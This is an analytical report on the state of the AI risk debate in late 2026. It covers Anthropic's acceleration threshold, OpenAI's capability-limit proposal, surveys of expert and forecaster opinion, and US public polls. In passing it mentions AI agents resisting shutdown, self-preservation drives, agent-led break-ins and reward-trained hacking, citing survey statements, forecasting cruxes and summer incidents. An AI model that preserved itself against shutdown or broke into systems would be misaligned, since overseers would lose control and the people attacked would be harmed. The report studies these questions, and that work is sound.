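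According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers could not check it. Anthropic said the information could accelerate other developers. This concern is reasonable, and people who fear an AI race should share it. But the redactions also make it harder to challenge Anthropic, whatever its motive.

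METR was at least free to say that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic had the right to veto publication of an October review of a different part of the August report, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic removed nothing from that review, but the reviewers had seen only the internal report. For the November assessment, METR also saw extensive private data, so its assessment rested on better evidence, though less of that evidence was published.

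On 10 November Anthropic told investors in an amended share prospectus that it had met the threshold. It said it based the decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In the version from eight days earlier, it had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

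Acting on a forecast is more cautious than waiting for proof, because tests show faster progress only after the research behind it is done. But in the filing, Anthropic did not specify which future models it meant, how much acceleration it expected or when. Outsiders therefore had to take the forecast on trust, as they would have had to take an announcement that Anthropic was still below the threshold.

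Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop anything. Under its 2023 approach, the company would have had to pause if it reached a dangerous level without the required safeguards. Its current policy calls for more security research and testing, and for central records of all critical AI development, which AI systems search for security threats and for misconduct by staff or models. Anthropic also recommends stricter measures to the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

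The threshold also measures progress that Anthropic's business needs. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. If this reading is right, Anthropic has to report as a danger the same progress it must make to satisfy its shareholders.

### Proposed limits on capability

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

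OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to define a limit. A model that gives every correct next word a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives each a one-in-five chance has a perplexity of 5, so a lower number means better prediction. Developers already calculate perplexity routinely, and they could compare their results if they all used the same text and counted words in the same way.

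Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December by publishing the company's own figures and offering to work on the problem together. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that developers could easily game it, and that a limit based on it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is serious because training by reward can make a model much better at completing tasks, including hacking, without making it better at predicting text. Most of the work that OpenAI and Anthropic paused after the summer's incidents was reinforcement learning, so a limit on perplexity alone might not have restricted it.

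Like Anthropic's June proposal, OpenAI's plan would restrict a developer only once its competitors had agreed, so any company can support it while carrying on as before. Developers would also have to agree on who decides whether safeguards are adequate, a judgement they now mostly make themselves. Kaplan's figures required little sacrifice from Anthropic, but a developer can provide such figures without waiting for anyone else.

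## What experts believe and why they disagree

Gavin Newsom asked experts for better evidence after he vetoed California's first AI safety bill, and the people who signed the 2025 superintelligence statement want the technology banned until most scientists agree that it is safe. Both requests rely on being able to find out what experts think. Researchers have tried surveys, interviews and forecasting contests, but the answers depend heavily on whom they ask and how they word the question.

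### The largest survey of AI researchers

Grace, Stewart and colleagues ran the largest survey in October 2023, seven months after the pause letter (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They surveyed 2,778 people who had published the year before at five leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Nearly all of them estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Each person was randomly assigned one of three wordings of this question. Everyone also got a more general question about the long-run effects of AI that can do every task better and more cheaply than people.

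| What they estimated the chance of | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or a similar loss of power | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causing it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

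A few high answers can give a group a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. For example, if five researchers answered 0%, 1%, 5%, 20% and 55%, the middle answer would be 5%, but the 55% would pull the average up to 16.2%. Quoting only the mean makes the typical researcher sound three times as worried as they are. But the median alone hides the large minority, 47% of those who got the first question, who put the chance at 10% or higher.

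About 68% of these researchers thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome.

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, so extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Yet researchers asked about loss of control gave higher estimates than those asked about extinction from AI in general. Different people answered each question, so no one contradicted themselves, but the difference is larger than chance would usually produce between random groups. Naming a cause may have made the outcome easier to picture.

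Wording mattered even more for dates. The researchers gave even odds that AI would be able to do every task better than people by 2047, but did not give even odds for every occupation until 2116, although an occupation is largely a set of tasks. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), a forum post, describes a study in which wording affected college graduates' answers even more. Those who estimated the risk of extinction as a percentage gave a median of 5%. Those who answered in the form "1 in X", with some examples of rare events to guide them, gave a figure of about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller. AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed, but the 5% in the table is still not a precise measurement.

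The survey also suggests how researchers responded to the warnings of 2023. Grace's team had asked many of the same questions in the summer of 2022, and ChatGPT, the pause letter and the extinction statement all came out between the two surveys. The mean answer to the first extinction question barely changed, from 15.7% to 16.2%. On the general question, the share of researchers who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%. Meanwhile, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved 13 years earlier. Researchers expected faster progress but were not more worried about its results. Their worry might have fallen further without the letters, but a survey cannot show that.

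Worrying about extinction did not necessarily mean wanting AI progress to slow. About 35% of respondents said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% chose faster progress and 27% the current speed. They agreed much more about safety research, which 70% wanted society to make a higher priority.

The peer-reviewed version of the paper came out in October 2025, but it reports survey answers from 2023. In July 2025, Katja Grace replied to AlexChalk's forum post *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey "should be out soon". The 2023 results still appear to be the latest the team has published. They are a poor guide to what AI researchers think after the agent incidents of 2026.

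### Tools and agents

In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers, presented each with the standard arguments for existential risk, and asked what they thought. Gates found that the researchers preferred technical material by others in AI to philosophical arguments. Field later transcribed 42 of the interviews, used a language model to extract the main objections, and turned the most common ones into nine statements for a survey of 111 experts. Several statements refer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at scientific and technical research.

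| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs | 51% |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% |
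| We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly | 35% |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 17% |

The 77% figure, which people worried about AI are most likely to quote, is weaker evidence for their view than it sounds. Since 77% and 42% add up to 119%, at least 19% of the experts must have agreed both that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and that AGI is too far away to worry about. Someone could consistently hold both views if they fear a catastrophe from simpler AI or think that concern is part of any engineer's job, but holding them does not amount to supporting a pause.

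Field found that experts' answers tended to go together. Those who saw AI as a "controllable tool" thought that future systems would have no goals of their own, that people could switch them off and that others exaggerated the risk. Those who saw it as an "uncontrollable agent" expected it to develop a drive to preserve itself and thought researchers should worry. Samuel and Wiener disagreed in a similar way in 1960.

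These labels help describe the argument, because someone who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to ask whether it will resist being switched off. It is less clear that experts divide into two camps. Field linked two beliefs if the correlation between them was at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Opinions that varied smoothly, with most people somewhere in the middle, could produce the same links.

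Many of the experts did not know the vocabulary of AI safety. "Instrumental convergence" is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Of those surveyed, 63% had never heard of the term or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it at least fairly well. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) People can know the idea without knowing the term, though, and half of the experts agreed that advanced AIs would develop a drive for self-preservation, which is much the same thing.

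Field's reading experiment changed few experts' minds. After reading, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people reached that stage, about 22 for each passage. Readers found a passage by the computer scientist Stuart Russell the most convincing. Some commented in writing on the quality of the evidence. One objected to extrapolating from a graph, and another complained of drama in place of evidence.

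### The people who did not reply

Only about 10% of the people Field contacted took part, and 77% of those participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If only 40% of the people who didn't take part agree, the true share of everyone contacted is 0.10 × 77% + 0.90 × 40%, or about 44%, a minority. That is plausible. If 90% of them agree, the true share is about 89%. The replies alone are compatible with anything from about 8% to 98%, though those extremes are implausible.

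Grace's team had a better response rate, 15% of about 18,500 working email addresses, and did more to limit the problem. They paid people $50 and described the topic only as the future of AI progress, so that recipients could not easily base their decision to take part on their views about risk. In the peer-reviewed version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compared public information about 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents. People who worked in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and researchers with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to take part. Neither difference should matter much, because people in industry and academia gave the same median answer on extinction, and heavily cited researchers were about as worried as the rest.

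This check suggests that the people who responded were similar in job and seniority to those who didn't, but it doesn't measure what the nonrespondents believed. If only 20% of them would have put the risk of extinction at 10% or higher, the true share would be 24% instead of 47%, which is still a substantial minority of the field.

Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports answers to nearly the same extinction question from people attending a talk at Harvard University in March 2026 about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the median answer among 89 attendees was between 40% and 60%, roughly ten times the researchers' median. Most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such a talk, though the question also asked respondents to assume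 that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which may have raised their answers.

### What specialists in AI risk worry about

In the three-round Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, 272 specialists in AI risk scored the severity of 24 risks from 1 to 5. They expected the most severe harm from five of them:

- AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design
- competition between developers or states
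- weapons and cyberattacks
- the concentration of power
- false information

These risks pose very different problems for a government. A law against AI-designed weapons would do nothing about false information, and a law against either would not stop companies from racing each other. Dangerous capabilities and competition also tied at 3.49, so the ranking is less exact than it looks.

The experts also estimated the risks if organisations take practical precautions. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition and from false information then fell to 10% or lower. It stayed above 10% for dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and concentrated power. It was also above 10% for two risks that had not been among the five most severe: environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. A government deciding where to fund precautions would therefore need a list of the risks they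 reduce most, which differs from a list of the most severe risks.

The panel's probabilities are hard to believe when taken together. It gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance each of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if no extra precautions are taken, and the other six more than 5% each. If the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸ × 0.95⁶, or about 89%. They are not independent, because one event could belong to several categories, so the figure the panel had in mind must be lower, but at least 21.5%, its estimate for dangerous capabilities alone.

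Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports more cautious forecasts from another panel of experts, made in May and June 2026. The median expert gave no more than a one-in-four chance that by 2031 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. Saeri and colleagues used the same financial threshold but set the death threshold at a million, although their definition also included harms with no price, such as the collapse of democracy. Specialists in a danger may judge it more accurately than others or may overestimate it, and it is impossible to tell which from the two panels' figures.

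### The tournament that was supposed to settle it

One response to such disagreements is to have people compete to make accurate forecasts. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It brought together 80 superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, the participants spent four months on a four-stage process that rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

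The tournament's organisers hoped that the experts, who knew the subjects, and the superforecasters, who were skilled at prediction, would learn from each other. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, a blog post about the results, notes that the two groups' views did not converge. The median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. The plausible range for the experts' median ran from about 0.5% to 10%, so the gap could be much smaller or larger than these figures suggest.

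In April and May 2023 the institute tried again with a much smaller group, recruiting 11 people who were very concerned about AI and 11 sceptics for an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. All the concerned participants were experts, most of them recommended by people in or close to the effective altruism movement, which has long funded work on AI risk. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and the other two were experts. Over eight weeks they read background material, argued online and on video calls, and looked for "cruxes", questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds the most.

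| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median time spent | 80 hours | 31 hours |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of powerful AI by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| When AI will replace people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

"Catastrophe" here means an existential one, and "powerful AI" means AI that outperforms people at more than 95% of the mental work the economy needs. Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that many participants who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. The gap between the concerned group and the sceptics narrowed by about a fifth in percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group lowered its estimate. Its final estimate was still more than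 160 times the sceptics'.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so poor understanding was not a good explanation for the disagreement. Their disagreement was also not mainly about the next few years. One of the best cruxes found was whether METR or a similar evaluator would conclude that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups by 2030.

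The two groups differed more about what would happen after AI became powerful. They disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements are about causes and forecasts more than values, much like those Koçak and colleagues found among podcast guests.

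The two groups had different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from the observation that less intelligent species often died out when a more intelligent one arrived, as large mammals did on most continents after humans reached them. Both observations are true, and the dispute is about which is the better precedent for AI. The concerned group also trusted arguments with many logical steps more than the sceptics did. Uncertainty adds up across the steps, so if each of six steps is 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion is only about 26% likely. But a 26% chance of extinction would still be alarming, and breaking an event into more steps does not make it less likely.

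The groups agreed much more about a wider set of harms over a longer period. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years. In the institute's 2026 panel, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts about smaller disasters, putting the chance of an AI event with 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with the experts' 62%. So a superforecaster who considers extinction very unlikely may still favour rules on AI in power grids and hospitals.

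The collaboration's participants were selected because they disagreed strongly, so they are not typical experts. They had already resisted the other side's arguments and may have been especially likely to keep doing so. The result shows that weeks of good-faith discussion can leave such people still disagreeing widely, but people with weaker opinions might change their views more.

The sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would do more than theory to change their minds. The incidents of July 2026 are the kind of evidence they asked for, but do not clearly answer the question about METR, because they did not show that an agent could avoid being shut down. The institute's latest panel answered its questions before the companies disclosed the incidents.

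### Were the forecasters right about AI progress?

By 2025 the institute could check 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, including four about what AI could do. The first three rows of the table cover the best models' scores on standard tests. The percentages are the chances each group had given to what actually happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
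| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Anyone who failed to foresee how quickly language models would improve was likely to get all four results wrong, so the errors are not independent.

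Researchers in the field made a similar mistake. In 2023, Grace's respondents gave AI a 50% chance of solving a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by about 2050. OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems in September 2026, and Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The solution came about 24 years before the date in the forecast. This one result does not refute the forecast, because the respondents had allowed for some chance of an early success.

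The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives two reasons not to assume that the people who saw this progress coming are also right about extinction. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters were about as accurate as experts in their own fields, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. The correlation between participants' short-term accuracy and their estimates of long-term risk was also close to zero.

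The experts' advantage on AI may partly reflect a general tendency to expect rapid change in their own subjects, which would help their forecasts only where change is rapid. Experts were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about green technology, where progress turned out to be slow. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year from the air by 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the real figure was 0.01 million. This is only a possible explanation, because the experts on the two subjects were not necessarily the same people.

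Nearly all of the disagreement between the two groups in the adversarial collaboration is about whether powerful AI would cause an existential catastrophe. If the group medians are treated as the views of two people, the sceptic's 0.12% is roughly a 90% chance of powerful AI by 2100 multiplied by a 0.13% chance that it then causes such a catastrophe. The concerned person's 20% is roughly 88% multiplied by 23%. If rapid progress persuaded the sceptic that powerful AI was certain, the sceptic's estimate would rise only to 0.13%. Predicting AI progress accurately therefore answers only part of the question, and mathematics test scores provide very little evidence about whether powerful AI would be catastrophic.

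Progress can still affect that second number, because rapid change leaves people less time to adapt. Experts on the institute's 2026 panel estimated the chance that, by 2100, an AI catastrophe will kill more than 10% of people within five years. Their median estimate was 2% if progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Forecasters who expected slow progress in 2022 therefore have reason to reconsider their estimates of the risk, though the progress does not prove anyone else's estimate correct.

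Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* looked at a group in which three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that AI able to outperform people at everything would lead to something as bad as extinction. The group's median forecasts for tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. This accuracy is a reason to consider their views on the speed of AI research, and good evidence against the claim that worried people merely exaggerate what AI can do, but it does not test their views on what such AI would do to people.

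### Is scepticism a form of ignorance?

Field suggests scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it. Some sceptics explain concern about AI risk the same way. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of researchers said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

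Some evidence supports Field's view. Among experts who were at least fairly familiar with the term "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI that is more capable than the people in charge of it), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. In the larger survey, people who had thought a lot about the question gave a median 9% chance of extinction, compared with 5% among those who had thought little about it.

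But people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject, and that alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose 200 of 1,000 researchers are worried. Half of the worried ones read up on AI safety, and so do a tenth of the other 800. The readers are then 100 worried people and 80 unworried ones, so 56% of readers are worried, compared with 12% of non-readers. It would look as if reading causes worry, although nobody in the example changed their mind. Grace and colleagues raise the same possibility about their own figures.

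Field's comparison also rests on few people. About 26 experts knew "scalable oversight" well, so the 15% of them who agreed that people can always turn AI off were about four people. Roughly ten of the people in the survey were AI safety researchers, who on average disagreed strongly with that statement. If all ten knew the term and none agreed, then four of the remaining 16 agreed, or 25%. That is still less than 41%, but chance could easily produce such a difference in a group of 16.

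The adversarial collaboration is a harder test of the ignorance explanation. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject and could explain the case for concern well, yet their estimate rose only from 0.10% to 0.12%. Lack of exposure to the arguments therefore does not explain their scepticism. However, most of them were professional-standard forecasters, and an AI researcher who has never considered the question might react differently.

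Kestin and Soares found no link between how much their Harvard audience had already heard about the arguments and how high they rated the risk before the talk, perhaps because many of them came out of worry. The most concerned experts in Field's survey had a knowledge gap too. They were slightly less familiar with ordinary machine learning, and a sceptic could blame their concern on that with about as much justification.

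Both explanations are probably partly true. Some researchers dismiss arguments they have never read, and some people read the arguments because they were already afraid. A single survey cannot separate these explanations, because it measures knowledge and worry at the same time. Someone could test them by offering a semester-long course on AI risk, including the best objections, to a random half of a group of willing researchers, then asking the whole group the same questions a year later.

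## What opinion polls show about public concern

The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement calls for a ban on superintelligence that would last until the public strongly supports building it, so lifting the ban would require measuring public opinion. Pollsters have asked Americans about AI many times since 2023, but mostly with questions they used only once. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* explains that such surveys make it hard to tell whether opinion has changed.

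### A question YouGov has repeated since 2023

The polling company YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". YouGov (2023) asked this on 3 April 2023, less than two weeks after the pause letter.

| Date | People asked | Very or somewhat concerned |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 20,810 | 46% |
| 7–11 April 2023 | 1,000 | 46% |
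| 20 November 2023 | 1,989 | 43% |
| 27 November–3 December 2024 | 1,110 | 36% |
| March 2025 | – | 37% |
| 27–30 June 2025 | 1,112 | 43% |
| 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 | 45% |

The low figure for late 2024 comes from MarketingProfs, and the 2025 figures come from YouGov (2025). Polls of about 1,100 people have a margin of error of about four percentage points, so two polls need to differ by about six points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The fall to 36% and the later rise to 45% are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the difference between 43% and 45% could be.

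Americans were about as worried in April 2026 as they had been three years earlier. The share who were "very concerned" also changed little, from 19% in the first poll to 18% in both YouGov's November 2023 poll and the April 2026 poll.

Concern was high when GPT-4 and the pause letter were new. The November 2023 poll took place three days after OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman. Concern was lowest about two years after ChatGPT came out, and had risen again by June 2025. The timing doesn't show what caused these changes, but neither Anthropic's announcement of Claude Mythos Preview nor OpenAI's disclosure of the attack on Hugging Face can explain the rise. The latest poll in the table, from YouGov (2026), ended five days before the announcement and more than three months before the disclosure.

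Pew Research Center asks Americans a broader question, whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. Its *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) reports that 38% said it did in 2022 and 52% in 2023, and that the figure has since stayed between 50% and 52%. It held roughly steady in 2024, even though fewer people worried about extinction that year.

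Within that steady total, views changed in opposite directions by age. Pew Research Center's *Young adults’ worry over AI continues to climb* (2026) reports that the share of people under 30 who were more concerned than excited rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in June 2026. Among people aged 50 to 64, it fell from 59% to 47%. Gallup (2026) also found that young adults in particular had become more sceptical in 2026, but said that Americans' attitudes had improved over the two years before. YouGov found that attitudes had worsened during part of that time, as the share expecting AI to affect society badly rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025.

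### Liberals and conservatives

In 2023, American conservatives were slightly more likely than liberals to worry about AI ending humanity (45% to 42%). By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Unless moderates became much less worried, more Americans were concerned than in 2023.

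Republicans have also overtaken Democrats in their trust in AI. In late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest, according to Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026). By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely changed, at 46%.

Donald Trump's return to office in January 2025 may partly explain why liberals became more worried about extinction from AI while conservatives' worry hardly changed. Trump has promoted AI as a source of investment and jobs, which could have made his supporters trust it more and his opponents trust it less. Liberals may also have been reacting to more capable models or to news about jobs. But conservatives saw the same models and much of the same news, which makes a political explanation more plausible.

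Democrats and Republicans differ less about what the government should do. In the Rutgers survey, 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans wanted strict regulation of AI. In a June poll of voters, the advocacy group AIPI (2026) found negligible differences between the parties on safety rules. This agreement is about rules in general, and it may not last when a particular bill is under debate.

About 40% of Americans trusted neither party on AI in an Associated Press-NORC poll reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Only about half of the Democrats and half of the Republicans thought their own party would handle it better.

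### The polls of September 2026

Several pollsters asked about AI in the weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation and Dario Amodei's call for a slowdown. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,202 adults between 24 and 27 September and has a margin of error of 3.5 points.

| View | Share |
|---|---|
| Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
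| AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development | 86% |
| AI companies should slow down | 47% |
| AI companies should stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated | 30% |
| Has some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies | 24% |
| AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 53% |

The share of Americans who said AI was likely to harm them had barely changed since March, despite the summer's break-ins and the warnings that followed. Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) gives the March figure as 55%, up 11 points from April 2025, so the large increase came before the break-ins. People may have thought that an attack on a company that hosts AI models had little to do with their daily lives.

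Opposition to having a new data centre nearby grew from 65% in March to 72%, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), which links the backlash to rising electricity prices.

A CBS News poll published on 18 September also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most people worried about AI models harming people on their own initiative, although they were optimistic about scientific advances. When people had to choose in Quinnipiac's poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to do harm and 33% about autonomous agents. The warnings that drew the most attention that month were mainly about autonomous agents.

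The AP-NORC poll, taken on almost the same days as Quinnipiac's, found that 64% of 2,140 adults thought AI was developing too fast. Another 27% thought the speed was about right, and 8% thought it was too slow. About three-quarters of Democrats said "too fast", compared with about half of Republicans.

Polls had already found majorities in favour of more cautious AI development before the incidents of 2026. In April 2023, 69% of Americans told YouGov they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In May 2025, 77% wanted companies to develop AI slowly and get it right the first time, according to Axios' *Americans to business* (2025). That autumn, nearly three-quarters of the 2,000 adults in the Future of Life Institute's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) favoured slow, regulated development, though the institute was campaigning for a ban on superintelligence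 at the time. The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend.

On 29 September, Trump announced that AI companies had agreed to voluntary self-regulation, including safety assessments by outsiders. In the Quinnipiac poll published the next day, 86% of Americans supported making safety standards compulsory, and 69% said it was important to stay ahead of China. Quinnipiac did not ask which mattered more, so politicians could cite the poll either for or against stricter rules.

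### Believing in a danger and ranking it first

These figures don't measure how much AI matters to people compared with other issues. *The Argument*, an American magazine, asked about both extinction risk and voters' top issues in a poll of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reports that 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues. About 93% of those who thought extinction likely, or a quarter of all voters polled, did not put AI in their top two.

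Only about 2% of all voters both named AI as a top issue and thought it likely to wipe out humanity. Another 4% or so named AI but did not think extinction likely, so about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly must have had some other reason for doing so.

The title's "don't care" goes too far. A nurse who expects AI to end humanity around 2090 but is behind on her rent may use her two choices on problems that her vote could affect sooner. Some people also feel powerless. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry was losing his job, told the Associated Press, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it."

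*The Argument* took its poll before the July incidents. Jain argued that opinion can move quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and compared AI to abortion. Polls had shown that ending the national right to abortion was unpopular, but they hadn't shown how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The summer's break-ins were real, but few voters felt their effects. A pollster would have to repeat the question about top issues to find out whether the incidents and warnings made AI more important to voters.

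By the end of September, AI had become a key issue in the midterm elections. Claims Journal attributes this to data centres' effects on local communities and to fears of job losses. That fits the finding that most voters who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction.

### How the wording changes the answer

YouGov's question combines how likely people think extinction is with how bad they think it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may be very concerned because everyone would die, while someone who puts it at 30% but expects it in 500 years may not be. YouGov would count only the first person as worried, and a pollster who asked whether extinction was likely would probably count neither.

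In its second poll of April 2023, YouGov asked separately how likely nine possible causes of human extinction were and how concerned people were about each. For AI, 44% said it was at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 46% were at least somewhat concerned. For an act of God, the figures were 62% for likelihood and 42% for concern, so people can evidently expect something without worrying about it.

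AI ranked fifth in concern among the dangers people were asked about, behind nuclear weapons and world war (both 66%), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%). A quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end humanity, so it takes little worry for people to say they are "somewhat concerned".

Naming a danger can make people more worried about it. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of people in this poll said they were at least somewhat concerned about human extinction. Then 66% said they were concerned about nuclear weapons causing it, although anyone worried about that should also worry about extinction in general. In another survey, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, which would cover both AI and nuclear weapons, and only 41% were concerned.

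People also choose AI less often when they have to choose among several dangers. In August 2025, YouGov (2025) asked 1,128 Americans to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. AI was picked by 16%, and nuclear war by 55%. Republicans picked AI more often than Democrats did (18% to 12%), but this may not mean they were more worried about it, because 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans.

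The 28-point gap between YouGov's 45% in April and Quinnipiac's 73% in September can't be read as a rise of that size, because the polls differed in wording and in how they recorded uncertainty. Quinnipiac asked whether future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", which is much easier to agree with than that AI "will cause" the end of the human race. In YouGov's poll 18% said they were not sure, while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no answer. Excluding the people who were unsure, YouGov's figure would be about 54%. The different wording and the events of the summer could each explain some of the remaining gap, but nobody can say how much.

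Headlines can also overstate what polls find. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covered a Politico poll from the same month, but the majority in its headline were people who thought AI could destroy humanity, and a person can think that without being terrified. When YouGov asked Americans in April how they felt about advances in AI, 54% chose "cautious" and 23% chose "scared".

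Changing a question's wording does not always make a clear difference. In April 2023, YouGov asked random thirds of its sample different versions of a question about a six-month pause in AI development. Support was 57% when the question included no arguments, 61% when it described the open letter calling for the pause, and 60% when it described both the letter and its critics. With only about 330 people per version, the test could have missed a small effect. But about a week earlier, the version describing the letter had received 69% support in a poll where people first answered a question about whether AI would become more intelligent than humans. That first question, the slightly different sample or fading news coverage may have affected support more than the wording did.

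### The public and the experts

AI experts are much more enthusiastic about AI than the public. In 2024 Pew put its question about concern and excitement to the public and to about 1,000 AI experts in the United States. Only 15% of the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 51% of the public, while 47% of the experts and 11% of the public were more excited than concerned. The experts may know more about what AI can do for people, but most of them also earn their living from it.

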